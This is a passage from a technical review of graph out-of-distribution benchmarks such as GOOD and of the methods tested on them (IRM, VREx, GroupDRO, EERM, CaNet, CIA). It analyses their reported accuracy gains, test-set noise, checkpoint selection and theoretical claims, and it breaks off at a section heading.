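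Other synthetic designs vary the amount of spurious information. Sun and colleagues test LRW-OOD with between 20 and 160 spurious dimensions. Suppose the worked example had k spurious features instead of one, each equal to the label plus independent noise of variance 1, with no disturbance in training. Their average would predict the label more accurately than any one of them, and ERM would give them a total weight of k/(k + 1), which grows with k.

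| Number of spurious features | Total weight on them | Weight on x1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 160 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

If the noise is independent across dimensions, 20 dimensions are enough to make ERM almost ignore the invariant feature, and adding another 140 changes little. Adding dimensions has less effect when they share most of their noise. The number of dimensions alone is therefore a poor measure of how hard the task is.

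Wang and colleagues also tested GRM on Cora-Mix, where the share of spurious features is adjustable. Setting the share to zero gives a baseline on the same graph, which isn't possible with real datasets. Accuracy falls sharply between a share of 0 and 0.1, which fits the pattern in the table, where the first few spurious features cause most of the drop. But if the spurious features replace original ones, part of the fall would come from losing useful information.

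### Splitting by structure instead

Bazhenov and colleagues object to GOOD's overall approach. They argue that pure covariate or concept shifts are rare in practice and that the two usually occur together. Creating a pure shift requires knowing which features determine the label, which merely correlate with it and which are independent of it. They consider this feasible only for synthetic graphs or real graphs with added synthetic features, which makes GOOD's method hard to apply to new datasets.

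The calculation about publication year supports the first part of this criticism, since a split labelled as covariate shift can also contain concept shift. But the criticism is weaker for a benchmark meant specifically to test spurious correlations, because knowing the role of each feature is then an advantage, even if this requires an artificial feature such as the colour in CBAS.

Their alternative needs neither labels nor extra information about the nodes. They compute a structural property for every node, sort the nodes by it, and use one end of the list for training and the other for testing. They propose three such properties:

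- **Popularity:** the node's PageRank, which is how often a random walk along the edges visits it if the walk occasionally restarts at a random node. Training uses the most popular nodes, as when annotators label the most cited papers first.
- **Locality:** a version of PageRank in which the walk always restarts at the same node, here the one with the highest ordinary PageRank. Training uses nodes close to that node, as when someone collects a social network by following friendship links.
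- **Density:** the share of pairs among a node's neighbours that are themselves connected. A paper with four neighbours has six such pairs, so its density is 0.5 if three of them are connected. Training uses the nodes with the highest values.

In the main experiments, half the nodes are in-distribution (ID) and half are out-of-distribution (OOD). The most extreme 40% of all nodes form the OOD test set. Bazhenov and colleagues also tried smaller OOD shares. The table gives the relative fall in ERM's accuracy from ID to OOD test nodes, in per cent, averaged over eight datasets.

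| Share of nodes that are OOD | Popularity | Locality | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.4 | 13.6 | 5.5 |
| 30% | 3.3 | 4.7 | 6.2 |
| 10% | 6.4 | 1.0 | 10.6 |

Locality is by far the hardest shift when half the nodes are OOD and the easiest when only a tenth are. With 90% of the nodes in-distribution, the training data cover nearly every region of the graph, so distance from the starting node matters little. For density, a smaller OOD share leaves only the most extreme nodes for testing, and the drop in performance nearly doubles. The difficulty of a split depends on the share of nodes treated as OOD as well as on the property used to split them.

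Methods that need environment labels, such as DANN and Deep CORAL, require the data to be divided further. Bazhenov and colleagues split the range of each property into ten intervals and treat each interval as an environment. Nodes on either side of a boundary can be almost identical, so these environments are less distinct than environments based on different universities or languages.

The structural splits can be made from any graph and resemble some real shifts. For example, the time split of ogbn-arxiv also separates papers with high PageRank from those with low PageRank. But the structural splits don't control how node features relate to labels in the training and test sets. In the three datasets where Bazhenov and colleagues examined class proportions, the locality split changed them most, so part of its large effect may come from the mix of labels. A fall in accuracy on such a split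 shows that the network transfers poorly to another part of the graph, but this could happen even if the network doesn't rely on any spurious feature.

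## What the head-to-head comparisons show, and how far they can be trusted

Two studies compare the general methods on the same node datasets. In 2022, Gui and colleagues tested ERM, IRM, VREx, GroupDRO, DANN and Deep CORAL on GOOD's 14 shifted node splits. In 2024, Wang and colleagues reran all of these except DANN on 12 of the splits, in a paper proposing their own method. In both studies the general methods score about the same as ERM. Occasional larger gains appear, mostly on small datasets, but few persist when another team repeats the experiment or one detail of the procedure changes.

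### Six methods on GOOD's node splits

Gui and colleagues trained the same three-layer GCN with every method. They saved checkpoints of the network during training and tested the one that did best on a validation set. The table below uses the OOD validation set, and its scores are percentages averaged over 3 to 10 runs.

| Split | ERM | IRM | VREx | GroupDRO | DANN | Deep CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
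| Cora word, covariate | 64.86 | 64.77 | 64.80 | 64.72 | 64.77 | 64.72 |
| Cora degree, covariate | 56.30 | 56.28 | 56.30 | 56.29 | 56.10 | 56.35 |
| Arxiv year, covariate | 71.08 | 71.04 | 71.12 | 71.15 | 71.05 | 71.07 |
| Arxiv degree, covariate | 58.91 | 58.98 | 58.99 | 59.08 | 59.00 | 58.97 |
| CBAS colour, covariate | 76.00 | 76.00 | 77.14 | 76.14 | 77.57 | 75.86 |
| Twitch language, covariate | 48.95 | 47.21 | 48.99 | 47.20 | 48.98 | 49.64 |
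| WebKB university, covariate | 14.29 | 13.49 | 14.29 | 17.20 | 15.08 | 13.76 |
| Cora word, concept | 64.60 | 64.60 | 64.57 | 64.62 | 64.51 | 64.58 |
| Cora degree, concept | 60.54 | 61.23 | 60.58 | 60.65 | 60.78 | 60.58 |
| Arxiv year, concept | 67.32 | 67.41 | 67.37 | 67.45 | 67.28 | 67.42 |
| Arxiv degree, concept | 62.99 | 62.97 | 63.00 | 62.88 | 62.91 | 62.85 |
| CBAS colour, concept | 82.36 | 83.21 | 82.86 | 82.00 | 82.50 | 82.64 |
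| Twitch language, concept | 57.32 | 59.17 | 57.37 | 60.27 | 57.46 | 56.97 |
| WebKB university, concept | 27.83 | 27.52 | 27.83 | 28.14 | 26.91 | 28.75 |
| Average | 58.10 | 58.13 | 58.23 | 58.41 | 58.21 | 58.15 |

The methods perform almost identically on Cora and Arxiv, which have the largest test sets apart from Twitch. On the covariate split of Cora by word count, all six score within 0.14 points of one another. In 39 of the 40 comparisons between ERM and the five alternatives on these two datasets, the difference is less than 0.25 points. The exception is the concept split of Cora by degree, where IRM scores 0.69 points higher than ERM.

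Only five of the 70 comparisons across the 14 splits show a gain of more than one point. All five are on CBAS, Twitch or WebKB, and the largest is GroupDRO's gain of 2.95 points on the concept split of Twitch. That gain is small compared with ERM's drop of 23 points, from 80.3% on Twitch's ID test users to 57.3% on its OOD test users. On the covariate split of Twitch, GroupDRO scores 1.75 points lower than ERM.

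Some of the scores are too low for a comparison to mean much. Twitch has two classes, so random guessing would give 50%, and all six methods score below that on the covariate split. WebKB has five classes, so guessing would give 20%, and the six methods score between 13% and 17% on its covariate split. A method that raises accuracy from 14% to 17% on that split still has not learned to classify pages from a new university.

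Gui and colleagues also count how often each method comes first. GroupDRO does well by this count, with the best result on 8 of GOOD's 34 OOD splits, which include whole-graph tasks. Four of the eight are node splits, one of them a tie with SRGNN, and on three of these four GroupDRO leads ERM by 0.17 points or less. Overall, Gui and colleagues conclude that current methods can improve generalisation, "but not significantly".

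### The rerun with two networks

Wang and colleagues used GOOD's splits of Cora, Arxiv, CBAS and WebKB, but not Twitch. They trained a GAT and a GCN with three random seeds per method, and also chose checkpoints on the OOD validation sets. The table gives average accuracy over the six covariate splits or the six concept splits. The last two columns count wins and losses against ERM over all 24 combinations of split and network, excluding ties.

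| Method | GAT, covariate | GAT, concept | GCN, covariate | GCN, concept | Wins | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 57.74 | 59.57 | 57.52 | 60.75 | – | – |
| IRM | 57.59 | 59.46 | 57.12 | 60.84 | 10 | 9 |
| VREx | 58.46 | 59.83 | 57.62 | 60.98 | 15 | 7 |
| GroupDRO | 58.09 | 59.70 | 57.31 | 61.02 | 13 | 11 |
| Deep CORAL | 58.08 | 60.69 | 56.81 | 60.79 | 16 | 7 |

IRM is about as likely to lose to ERM as to beat it. Deep CORAL has the best record against ERM, with 16 wins and 7 losses, but a fair coin would produce a split at least that lopsided about 9% of the time. Deep CORAL's median gain is also below 0.1 points.

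The averages give CBAS and WebKB as much weight as Arxiv, although Arxiv's test sets are hundreds of times larger. For example, VREx leads ERM by 0.72 points on the covariate splits with GAT, but almost all of that lead comes from CBAS and WebKB. On the four Cora and Arxiv splits alone, VREx averages 62.50% and ERM 62.43%.

Changing the network had a much larger effect than changing the training method. On the concept split of Arxiv by degree, ERM scored 62.9% with GCN and 65.7% with GAT, while no general method improved on ERM by more than 0.25 points with either network. On the covariate split of WebKB, ERM scored 16.1% with GCN and 31.5% with GAT, but the learning rate also differed (0.001 for GCN and 0.1 for GAT), so the attention mechanism may not explain the gain. On CBAS, switching from GCN to GAT lowered ERM's accuracy by 13 points on the covariate split and 8 on the concept split.

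In real datasets, it is unclear whether there was a spurious feature to remove, so Wang and colleagues also built a small dataset in which they knew the role of each feature. It has four classes. In every environment, two invariant features have a mean of +1 or −1 depending on the class, with noise of variance 1. Under concept shift, two spurious features have means of +3 or −3, and the assignment of means to classes changes completely between the two training environments and again at test time. The change between training environments gives IRM and VREx very clear evidence that these features are unreliable.

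A classifier that ignored the edges and used only the signs of the invariant features would be right 71% of the time. A GCN would probably do worse, because the graph is random and averaging over neighbours blurs the features. Even so, the reported scores of 33.6% for ERM, 34.9% for IRM and 33.9% for VREx are low, given that guessing would score 25%. IRM and VREx beat ERM by only 1.3 and 0.3 percentage points, in a test that seems designed for them.

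### Small test sets and few runs

The covariate split of CBAS has 70 OOD test nodes. Three runs give 210 predictions, so each prediction accounts for 0.48 points of average accuracy. Every percentage in the rerun corresponds to a whole number of correct predictions out of 210, and the table shows these counts.

| Method | Correct out of 210, GAT | Correct out of 210, GCN |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 137 | 165 |
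| IRM | 137 | 165 |
| VREx | 140 | 166 |
| GroupDRO | 142 | 167 |
| Deep CORAL | 136 | 164 |

GroupDRO's 2.4-point lead with GAT is a difference of five predictions across all runs, or fewer than two nodes per run. With GCN, all five methods are within three predictions of one another.

The standard deviations in these papers measure how much a score varies between training runs on one fixed test set. They do not include how much it would vary with a different sample of test nodes. If the nodes were independent, this sampling would add a standard error of √(p·(1 − p)/n) for accuracy p on n nodes. For ERM in GOOD, that is 5.1 percentage points on the covariate split of CBAS, 3.1 on WebKB, 0.8 on Cora by word count and 0.2 on Arxiv by year. The true errors are probably larger, because nodes share neighbours.

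Both methods are tested on the same nodes, so the gap between them is less uncertain than either score, but it can still be very uncertain. Suppose that two networks differ on 10 of the 70 CBAS nodes, with one right on six of them and the other on four. The gap is 2.9 points, larger than any general method's gain on CBAS in either study. Yet if either network were equally likely to be the correct one on each of the 10 nodes, a split at least that uneven would occur about three times out of four.

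The WebKB results are even less reliable because they also vary greatly between runs. With GAT on the covariate split, the standard deviation over three runs was 6.1 points for ERM, 8.3 for VREx, 14.6 for EERM and 15.2 for CaNet. VREx led ERM by 2.65 points, but with standard deviations this large, both methods would need about 60 runs each for that lead to be twice its standard error.

Gui and colleagues list the scores from a single ERM run on the same split, which show how unstable WebKB results are even without a shift. The ID validation and ID test sets each have 61 pages drawn at random from the same universities, yet the network classified 59% of the first set correctly and 39% of the second. Part of the gap arises because they chose the checkpoint for its validation score, but a dataset that can produce such a gap is poorly suited to detecting gains of two or three points.

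GroupDRO beat ERM by 2.95 points on the concept split of Twitch, a much larger gap than different seeds or a different sample of users would normally produce. The test set had 7,925 users, and the standard deviations between runs were 0.18 points for ERM and 0.62 for GroupDRO. The weakness of this result is how Gui and colleagues chose the checkpoint.

### Which checkpoint to test

Gui and colleagues report each OOD score twice, once for the checkpoint that did best on ID validation data and once for the one that did best on OOD validation data. The table compares these two scores for ERM on the concept splits. The last column gives the largest gain over ERM by any of the five other general methods, with checkpoints chosen on OOD validation data.

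| Concept split | ERM, ID validation | ERM, OOD validation | Change | Largest gain by another method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora word | 64.20 | 64.60 | +0.40 | +0.02 |
| Cora degree | 60.38 | 60.54 | +0.16 | +0.69 |
| Arxiv year | 65.70 | 67.32 | +1.62 | +0.13 |
| Arxiv degree | 61.77 | 62.99 | +1.22 | +0.01 |
| CBAS colour | 82.22 | 82.36 | +0.14 | +0.85 |
| Twitch language | 48.57 | 57.32 | +8.75 | +2.95 |
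| WebKB university | 24.77 | 27.83 | +3.06 | +0.92 |

On five of these seven splits, choosing a better checkpoint for ERM improves the score more than replacing ERM with any other general method. On Twitch, it adds almost nine points without any change to the training. This is probably because a network relies more on the spurious correlation as training continues, and only data without that correlation can show when to stop. In the single Twitch run that Gui and colleagues describe in detail, the network chosen on ID data had a training score of 79.7%, compared with 74.8% for the one chosen on OOD data. The lower score is what one would expect if the second network came from an earlier stage of training.

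GroupDRO's gain on Twitch depends on the validation set used to choose the checkpoint. With ID validation, GroupDRO scored 47.4% and ERM 48.6%, so GroupDRO's 2.95-point lead became a 1.13-point deficit. Someone with no labelled users from outside the training distribution would have done slightly better with ERM, although neither network would have beaten guessing.

IRM's gain on the same split is smaller but more consistent, at 1.85 points with OOD validation and 1.20 with ID validation. Its ID accuracy was lower than ERM's, at 77.1% against 80.3%, as expected if the network relies less on a spurious correlation that helps on ID users. Among the general methods, this is the clearest example of the pattern in GOOD's node results. On Twitch's covariate split, however, IRM was 1.74 points worse than ERM with OOD validation.

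One drawback of OOD validation is that it requires labelled nodes from a shifted distribution. The concept split of CBAS has 140 of these, as many as it has training nodes. OOD validation can also select a worse model when the validation set is small. On the covariate split of CBAS, which has 70 validation nodes, it lowered ERM's accuracy from 77.6% to 76.0% and also lowered the scores of the other five general methods.

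Info-Jitter, the fluctuation during training described in *CGRL*, may help explain why the choice matters so much. Both a GCN and CaNet showed it when trained on Cora's high-degree papers, with the low-degree papers as OOD data, but not when there was no shift. If a network's quality changes a lot from one stage of training to the next, the result of comparing two methods depends partly on when each was stopped.

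### Unequal tuning and missing results

GOOD's ERM scores may understate what ordinary training can do, as the jump on WebKB with a new network and learning rate suggests. ERM had no settings of its own to tune, and Gui and colleagues fixed the shared settings in advance, with dropout at 0.5, no weight decay and one learning rate for nearly all methods on each dataset. Most of the alternatives had one setting of their own, and the researchers tried three values of it on each node split. EERM had two settings and a larger search. DomainBed, by contrast, tested 20 random combinations of settings for every method, including ERM.

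The exception to the shared learning rate favours EERM, which started at 0.005 on Twitch and WebKB, while all other methods started at 0.001. EERM's largest gain in GOOD was 10 points, on the covariate split of WebKB, so the method's effect on that gain can't be separated from the effect of the higher learning rate.

For several methods, the hyperparameter search chose settings that make them nearly identical to ERM. For DANN, it chose a domain classifier weight of 0.001, the smallest value available, on four of the eight Cora and Arxiv splits and on the concept split of Twitch. On that Twitch split, with ID validation, ERM, VREx and DANN had OOD scores within 0.01 points of each other. On the concept split of WebKB, ERM, VREx, GroupDRO, DANN and Deep CORAL all scored 24.77% with a standard deviation of 0.43. Scores this close mean that the methods hardly changed the network's predictions.

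VREx can have no effect even with a large weight. If the losses in two environments are 0.60 and 0.62, their variance is 0.0001. A weight of 100 turns this into a penalty of 0.01, which is small beside the average loss of 0.61.

In the rerun, Wang and colleagues tried three or four hyperparameter values for each general method. They tried five or seven for their own method, depending on the network, and up to 20 combinations for its extended version with GAT. Their list of search ranges does not include CaNet, so it is unclear how well they tuned it. SRGNN's scores on two of Cora's splits are identical for GAT and GCN, including the standard deviations, which is probably a copying error.

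EERM ran out of memory on Arxiv in both studies, as did CaNet, MatchDG, GTrans and CIT in the rerun. CaNet's own paper includes results on ogbn-arxiv, so its failure in the rerun came from the hardware or the implementation rather than a basic limit of the method. Several methods therefore lack scores on the dataset with the least noise, and readers have to judge them on Cora, CBAS and WebKB.

### EERM, CaNet and Mixup in other hands

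EERM's results are the least stable. The table gives its difference from ERM in percentage points. Some cells are empty because EERM ran out of memory on Cora in the GCN rerun, and because Wang and colleagues copied its scores from GOOD.

| Split | GOOD, GCN | Rerun, GCN | Rerun, GAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora word, covariate | −2.9 | – | −1.2 |
| Cora degree, covariate | +0.6 | – | −8.7 |
| CBAS colour, covariate | −23.1 | −38.1 | −4.8 |
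| WebKB university, covariate | +10.3 | +0.1 | +1.9 |
| Cora word, concept | −1.5 | – | −11.4 |
| Cora degree, concept | −2.2 | – | −13.3 |
| CBAS colour, concept | −18.1 | −20.7 | −13.6 |
| WebKB university, concept | 0.0 | +0.5 | −0.3 |

The ten-point gain on WebKB shrinks to 0.1 points in the GCN rerun. It also shrinks to 0.3 points in GOOD itself if the checkpoint comes from ID validation, where EERM scored 11.9% and ERM 11.6%. To save memory and time in the rerun, Wang and colleagues reduced the number of generated environments from 10 to 7 and the generator's steps per cycle from 5 to 1. These changes may have weakened EERM.

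A simpler explanation for EERM's heavy losses on CBAS is that it trains on copies of the graph with edited edges but unchanged labels. A node's label in CBAS is its position in the graph, so the edits can make the labels wrong. Even on the random split, which has no shift, EERM scored 89.1% and ERM 99.4%.

Wang and colleagues also tested EERM with its variance term replaced by their own alignment term. With GAT, this raised EERM's average on Cora's degree splits from 47.3% to 57.3%. Plain ERM still did better, averaging 58.3% on those splits, and it also beat the modified EERM on Cora's word-count splits and on CBAS. The variance term therefore explains only part of EERM's poor results, and the artificial environments may also do harm.

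Elliptic shows a similar pattern, as the large gain in EERM's own paper did not recur in the later experiments behind GRM and Co-Train.

Wu and colleagues report that CaNet improves accuracy by up to 27.4% over earlier methods, and it clearly beat ERM on their citation networks with artificial spurious features. In the rerun on GOOD, its largest gain was 3.1 points, on the concept split of CBAS with GCN. On average over the eight splits without Arxiv, CaNet was 0.7 points better than ERM with GCN and 0.8 points worse with GAT.

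These findings are compatible because the datasets differ. Ignoring a strong artificial feature can help a network much more than ignoring the differences created by a split by word count. On CBAS, the one dataset in the rerun with a strong artificial feature, CaNet beat ERM in all four comparisons, by 1.4 to 3.1 points. Each gain is small relative to the variation between runs, but because all four are in the same direction, they are mild evidence that CaNet reduces reliance on colour.

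Mixup has the best results in GOOD on several node splits, although it is not an invariance method. It scored 3.1 points above ERM on the concept split of Cora by degree, but 17.8 points below ERM on the concept split of CBAS. Its ID accuracy on that CBAS split was almost four points higher than ERM's, so it probably relied more on colour. The deficit there was 16.7 points in the GCN rerun, but only 1.2 with GAT. Gui and colleagues used a modified GCN for Mixup, as its published implementation requires, so Mixup and ERM differed in architecture as well as training method.

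### The gains that survive

The next table shows whether the most notable gains over ERM hold under both ways of choosing a checkpoint and with both networks in the rerun. It includes every gain of more than one point by a general method in GOOD, IRM's lead on Cora, and the main gains by EERM and Mixup. All figures are in percentage points, and a dash means that Wang and colleagues did not test that combination.

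| Method and split | GOOD, OOD validation | GOOD, ID validation | Rerun, GCN | Rerun, GAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GroupDRO, Twitch concept | +2.95 | −1.13 | – | – |
| IRM, Twitch concept | +1.85 | +1.20 | – | – |
| GroupDRO, WebKB covariate | +2.91 | +1.32 | −1.85 | +0.27 |
| DANN, CBAS covariate | +1.57 | +1.57 | – | – |
| VREx, CBAS covariate | +1.14 | +0.14 | +0.48 | +1.43 |
| IRM, Cora degree concept | +0.69 | +0.62 | +0.99 | +0.06 |
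| EERM, WebKB covariate | +10.32 | +0.26 | +0.07 | +1.85 |
| Mixup, Cora degree covariate | +1.90 | +1.45 | +2.11 | +1.47 |
| Mixup, Cora degree concept | +3.11 | +3.11 | +3.41 | +2.61 |
| Mixup, WebKB concept | +3.36 | +3.06 | +2.76 | +12.84 |

Among the general methods, only IRM has a gain that exceeds the noise and also appears in a second study. That gain is on Cora's degree-based concept split, where it is less than one point and disappears with GAT. IRM's gain on Twitch remains when the checkpoint changes, but the rerun did not test it. VREx and DANN show gains on CBAS in every comparison, but these amount to a few nodes.

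Mixup's gains on Cora by degree are the most reliable in the table. They probably do not come from removing spurious features, because Mixup also beats ERM by about 1.5 points when Gui and colleagues split Cora at random, which creates no shift. Cora by degree is also a structural shift. On the two node datasets where GOOD shifts only the features, Cora by word count and CBAS, no general method's gain clearly exceeds the noise.

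The methods that Wang and colleagues propose show the largest consistent gains. Cross-environment intra-class alignment (CIA) aligns nodes of the same class from different environments, and CIA-LRA is a version that needs no environment labels. Both beat ERM in all 24 comparisons, with a median gain of 1.0 points for CIA and 3.1 for CIA-LRA. Small test sets cannot explain this, since CIA-LRA also leads by an average of 1.4 to 2.7 points on Cora and Arxiv alone. On the concept split of CBAS with GCN, CIA-LRA raised accuracy from 82.1% to 94.5%.

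However, CIA-LRA had a larger search than its competitors, and a second network that learns how much weight to give each edge. On Cora with GAT, its average accuracy was 65.4%, compared with 61.2% for ERM. Without the edge weights it was 63.4%, so about half of the gain depends on edge weights that IRM, VREx and GroupDRO did not get. These results also come from the team that designed the method. The first results for EERM and CaNet came from their designers too, and the gains were much smaller when other researchers tested those methods. The same caution applies to *CGRL*, which reports beating strong baselines under several kinds of shift.

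## Why the general methods gain so little on nodes

The small gains of IRM, VREx and the other general methods have three competing explanations. Message passing may prevent the penalties from identifying the invariant features. The training environments may be too similar for a penalty to have any effect. Or the penalties may remove spurious features but keep only some of the invariant ones. Each explanation has some supporting evidence, but none of the supporting studies tested its explanation against the other two.

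### Labels that depend on distant nodes

Wang and colleagues developed the message-passing explanation from a graph version of the worked example:

y = (x1 after k rounds of averaging) + n1

x2 = (y after m rounds of averaging) + n2 + e

One round of averaging is the GCN's weighted sum over a node and its neighbours. With k = 2, a node's label depends on the x1 of nodes up to two steps away. As before, x1 is invariant and x2 is spurious, but a network must now also average x1 over the correct number of rounds, as well as ignore x2.

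Suppose a network already ignores x2 and predicts t1·a, where a is x1 after s rounds of averaging. Let b be x1 after k rounds. The IRMv1 penalty is zero only if this holds in every environment:

t1²·E[a²] − t1·E[a·b] = 0

Apart from t1 = 0, the only solution is t1 = E[a·b]/E[a²]. If s = k, then a and b are the same, so t1 = 1 in every environment. If s differs from k, the ratio depends on the graph's structure, which can vary between environments.

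For example, suppose k = 2, s = 1, and every node has three neighbours in one environment and eight in the other. If x1 is independent across nodes and no two neighbours of a node are linked to each other, the ratio for d neighbours is (3d + 1)/(d + 1)². The ratio is 0.63 in the first environment and 0.31 in the second, so no weight other than zero satisfies both. At the wrong depth, IRM treats the invariant feature as spurious because its best weight changes between environments. VREx has a similar problem because the losses of such a predictor generally differ between environments too.

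A GCN with a fixed number of layers cannot correct a wrong depth. Wang and colleagues therefore analyse a linear network that can, because each layer has trainable weights for the node itself and for its neighbours. They prove that the IRMv1 and VREx objectives have several solutions for this network, some of which use the spurious feature x2. They argue that both methods constrain only the loss in each environment, which is not enough for the network to learn the right depth.

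Wu and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in the theory behind EERM, where minimising the variance of the loss gives the weights (1, 0). The two results are compatible because they fixed the depth at the correct value. In their model, the label depends on one round of averaging and the predictor performs one round, so s = k = 1.

Wang and colleagues also discuss a second conflict, with a theorem in the EERM paper. According to the theorem, lowering the variance of the loss helps to reduce the information that the environment adds about the label once the representation is known. Wang and colleagues reply that the variance is only a loose upper bound on this information, so lowering the variance need not reduce the information.

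### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem covers linear regression with squared error, while the benchmarks test non-linear classifiers. It also proves only that bad solutions exist, not that training finds them. In the formal version for VREx, ignoring x2 is one of the solutions.

A more serious limitation is that the proofs for IRMv1 and VREx consider only the penalties, whereas real training also minimises the average loss. Wang and colleagues' proof that their own method succeeds relies on the average loss to find the correct depth, and the same could happen with IRMv1 and VREx. Suppose two training environments have the same structure and differ only in the variance of e. This variance affects the predictions only through x2, so either penalty can be zero only if the network ignores x2. Among the predictors that ignore x2, the one with the correct depth and t1 = 1 has the lowest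 average loss. With a large enough λ, both full objectives would therefore favour the invariant predictor.

The proofs also solve for points where the gradient of the penalty is zero, which need not be minima. In one step, a zero gradient for the final weights on x1 and x2 is taken to imply a zero gradient for the weights that control depth, which is not true in general. Raising a neighbour weight from zero adds another round of averaging, which changes the predictions differently from rescaling them.

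A wrong depth could still be a problem in the benchmarks, where every method used three layers. Wang and colleagues trained GCNs of several depths, and the table gives the OOD accuracy (%) at each depth on the degree splits. The three-layer scores are the ERM scores from the main comparison.

| Split | 1 layer | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers | 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora degree, covariate | 59.0 | 58.4 | 55.8 | 55.2 | – |
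| Cora degree, concept | 62.9 | 61.5 | 60.2 | 60.5 | – |
| Arxiv degree, covariate | – | 57.3 | 58.9 | 60.2 | 60.2 |
| Arxiv degree, concept | – | 63.3 | 62.9 | 65.4 | 63.9 |

Three layers were not the best choice on any of these splits. Changing the depth added between 1.3 and 3.3 points, more than IRM or VREx gained on any of them. But the most accurate depth is not necessarily the depth at which the labels arise, since extra layers can also overfit or blur the features. A more direct test would be to run IRM and VREx at each depth and check whether they gain more at the best one.

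The theorem also doesn't cover GroupDRO, DANN or Deep CORAL, which gain just as little. IRM and VREx bring no clear gain over ERM on DomainBed's photographs either, where the models use no message passing.

### CIA: aligning nodes of the same class

Wang and colleagues' remedy, CIA, minimises:

classification loss + λ·(average distance between the representations of same-class nodes from different environments)

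This is a form of the within-class alignment described earlier for DANN and Deep CORAL, and it resembles MatchDG. In the linear model, nodes of the same class in different environments have different values of e. A network that uses x2 therefore gives them different representations, and it can remove the distance between these only by ignoring x2. Minimising the average loss then gives the right depth and weight for x1. The proof assumes that the pattern of invariant features behind each class is the same in every environment.

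On the small four-class dataset described in the previous section, accuracy was 37.0% for CIA and 39.1% for CIA-LRA, compared with 33.6% for ERM.

These gains are larger than they look if the best achievable score is low. The network was a one-layer GCN, which would be right about 38% of the time using only the invariant features if every node in the random graph had five neighbours.

However, the result does not support the theorem's account of depth. A one-layer GCN has a fixed depth, so CIA's advantage cannot come from finding a better depth. It more likely comes from comparing nodes of the same class directly. Between the two training environments, each class's mean changes sign in one of the two spurious features. Before any averaging over neighbours, the mean squared difference between same-class nodes from different environments is 20 for a spurious feature and 2 for an invariant one.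 CIA therefore penalises reliance on spurious features ten times as heavily as reliance on invariant ones.

But it also penalises invariant features, because nodes of the same class are not identical, so a large λ can remove both spurious and invariant features. On the same dataset with λ = 0.5, CIA's accuracy fell to chance after about 50 passes through the data. At that point, the variance of the invariant representation within each class was 0.061 with λ = 0.05 and 0.011 with λ = 0.5. Restricting the alignment to directly connected nodes largely prevented the collapse. After 200 passes, accuracy under concept shift was 35.4% with this restriction and 25.3% without it.

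### Replacing the variance term in EERM

EERM improves when CIA replaces its variance term, and Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that VREx limits the performance of graph methods that use it. The table gives OOD accuracy in per cent with GAT, averaged over the covariate and concept splits.

| Method | Cora degree | Cora word | CBAS | WebKB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 58.3 | 64.1 | 69.9 | 28.6 |
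| VREx | 58.6 | 64.1 | 70.1 | 30.8 |
| EERM | 47.3 | 57.8 | 60.7 | 29.4 |
| EERM with CIA | 57.3 | 62.4 | 65.0 | 29.5 |
| CIA | 59.5 | 65.2 | 71.9 | 33.4 |

The first two rows suggest instead that the generated environments are a larger problem than the variance term. VREx does no harm when it uses the benchmark's own environments, but EERM, which applies the same variance penalty to generated environments, scores up to 11 points lower. CIA also does worse with generated environments than without them.

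### CIA-LRA: neighbours' labels instead of environments

CIA-LRA, short for localised reweighting alignment, uses the labels of neighbouring nodes to decide which same-class pairs to align. It considers only pairs within a few steps of each other and weights each pair by:

(difference in the shares of other classes among their neighbours) / (distance × difference in the share of their own class)

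It then rescales the weights to between 0 and 1. The reasoning is that neighbours from other classes contribute spurious features to a node's representation, while neighbours from its own class contribute invariant ones. The best pairs to align therefore differ in what they receive from other classes but not in what they receive from their own.

Suppose two machine-learning papers are two steps apart. The first has 60% machine-learning neighbours and 40% statistics neighbours, and the second has 50% machine learning and 50% biology. The shares of other classes differ by 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9 in total and the share of their own class by 0.1, so the weight before rescaling is 0.9/(2 × 0.1) = 4.5. If the second paper instead had 20% machine learning and 80% statistics, both differences would be 0.4 and the weight would be 0.5.

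Removing any one of the formula's three parts lowered CIA-LRA's average accuracy on the four Cora splits from 65.4% to between 63.2% and 63.9%, still above VREx's 61.3%.

The evidence that neighbours' labels reflect invariant and spurious features is weaker. To measure invariant features, Wang and colleagues used the representations of a network trained with VREx, although they prove that VREx may rely on spurious features. They acknowledge this and call the measure approximate. CIA-LRA's gains show that the weighting is useful, but it could help by making classes more compact without specifically removing spurious features.

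### Training environments that barely differ

IRM and VREx can only penalise differences between the training environments. Gui and colleagues deliberately gave GOOD's training concepts similar spurious correlations, so there is little for these methods to penalise.

The worked example shows how quickly a penalty loses its effect. If the variance v of the disturbance e still averages 1 over two training environments but the gap in v between them shrinks, the ERM solution stays the same, with a weight of 0.33 on x2 and an error of 3.33 at v = 25. The table gives the VREx solution at λ = 1000.

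| Values of v in training | Weight on x2 | Error at v = 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 2 | 0.07 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 and 1.1 | 0.24 | 2.08 |
| 0.99 and 1.01 | 0.33 | 3.29 |

A gap one tenth as large makes the penalty 100 times smaller, so λ must be 100 times larger to compensate. The same holds for IRMv1. A larger λ also magnifies sampling noise. With v at 0.9 and 1.1, the losses of the ERM solution differ by 0.022. If all variables are normally distributed, each environment needs about 3,600 independent nodes before this difference is as large as its standard error.

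This explanation fits GOOD's results on whole graphs, where each graph is a separate sample. In the concept split of GOOD-CMNIST, ERM's accuracy was 90.0% on ID test data and 42.9% on OOD test data, and the best general method reached only 43.3% on the OOD data. On the original Colored MNIST, IRM had raised accuracy from 17.1% to 66.9%. The two experiments differ in several ways, including the network and how the researchers chose the settings, so the contrast is only suggestive. Some gains on whole graphs were larger, up to IRM's five points on the concept split of GOOD-SST2, a dataset of sentences represented as grammar trees.

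Similarity between training environments cannot fully explain the small gains, because IRM and VREx also gained little in Wang and colleagues' four-class test, where the training environments differed sharply. It also doesn't explain why CIA beat ERM in every comparison on GOOD. However, CIA-LRA, which doesn't use environment labels, gained more than CIA, so part of CIA's advantage may have nothing to do with environments. Running CIA with randomly shuffled environment labels would show how large that part is.

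### Penalties that keep only some invariant features

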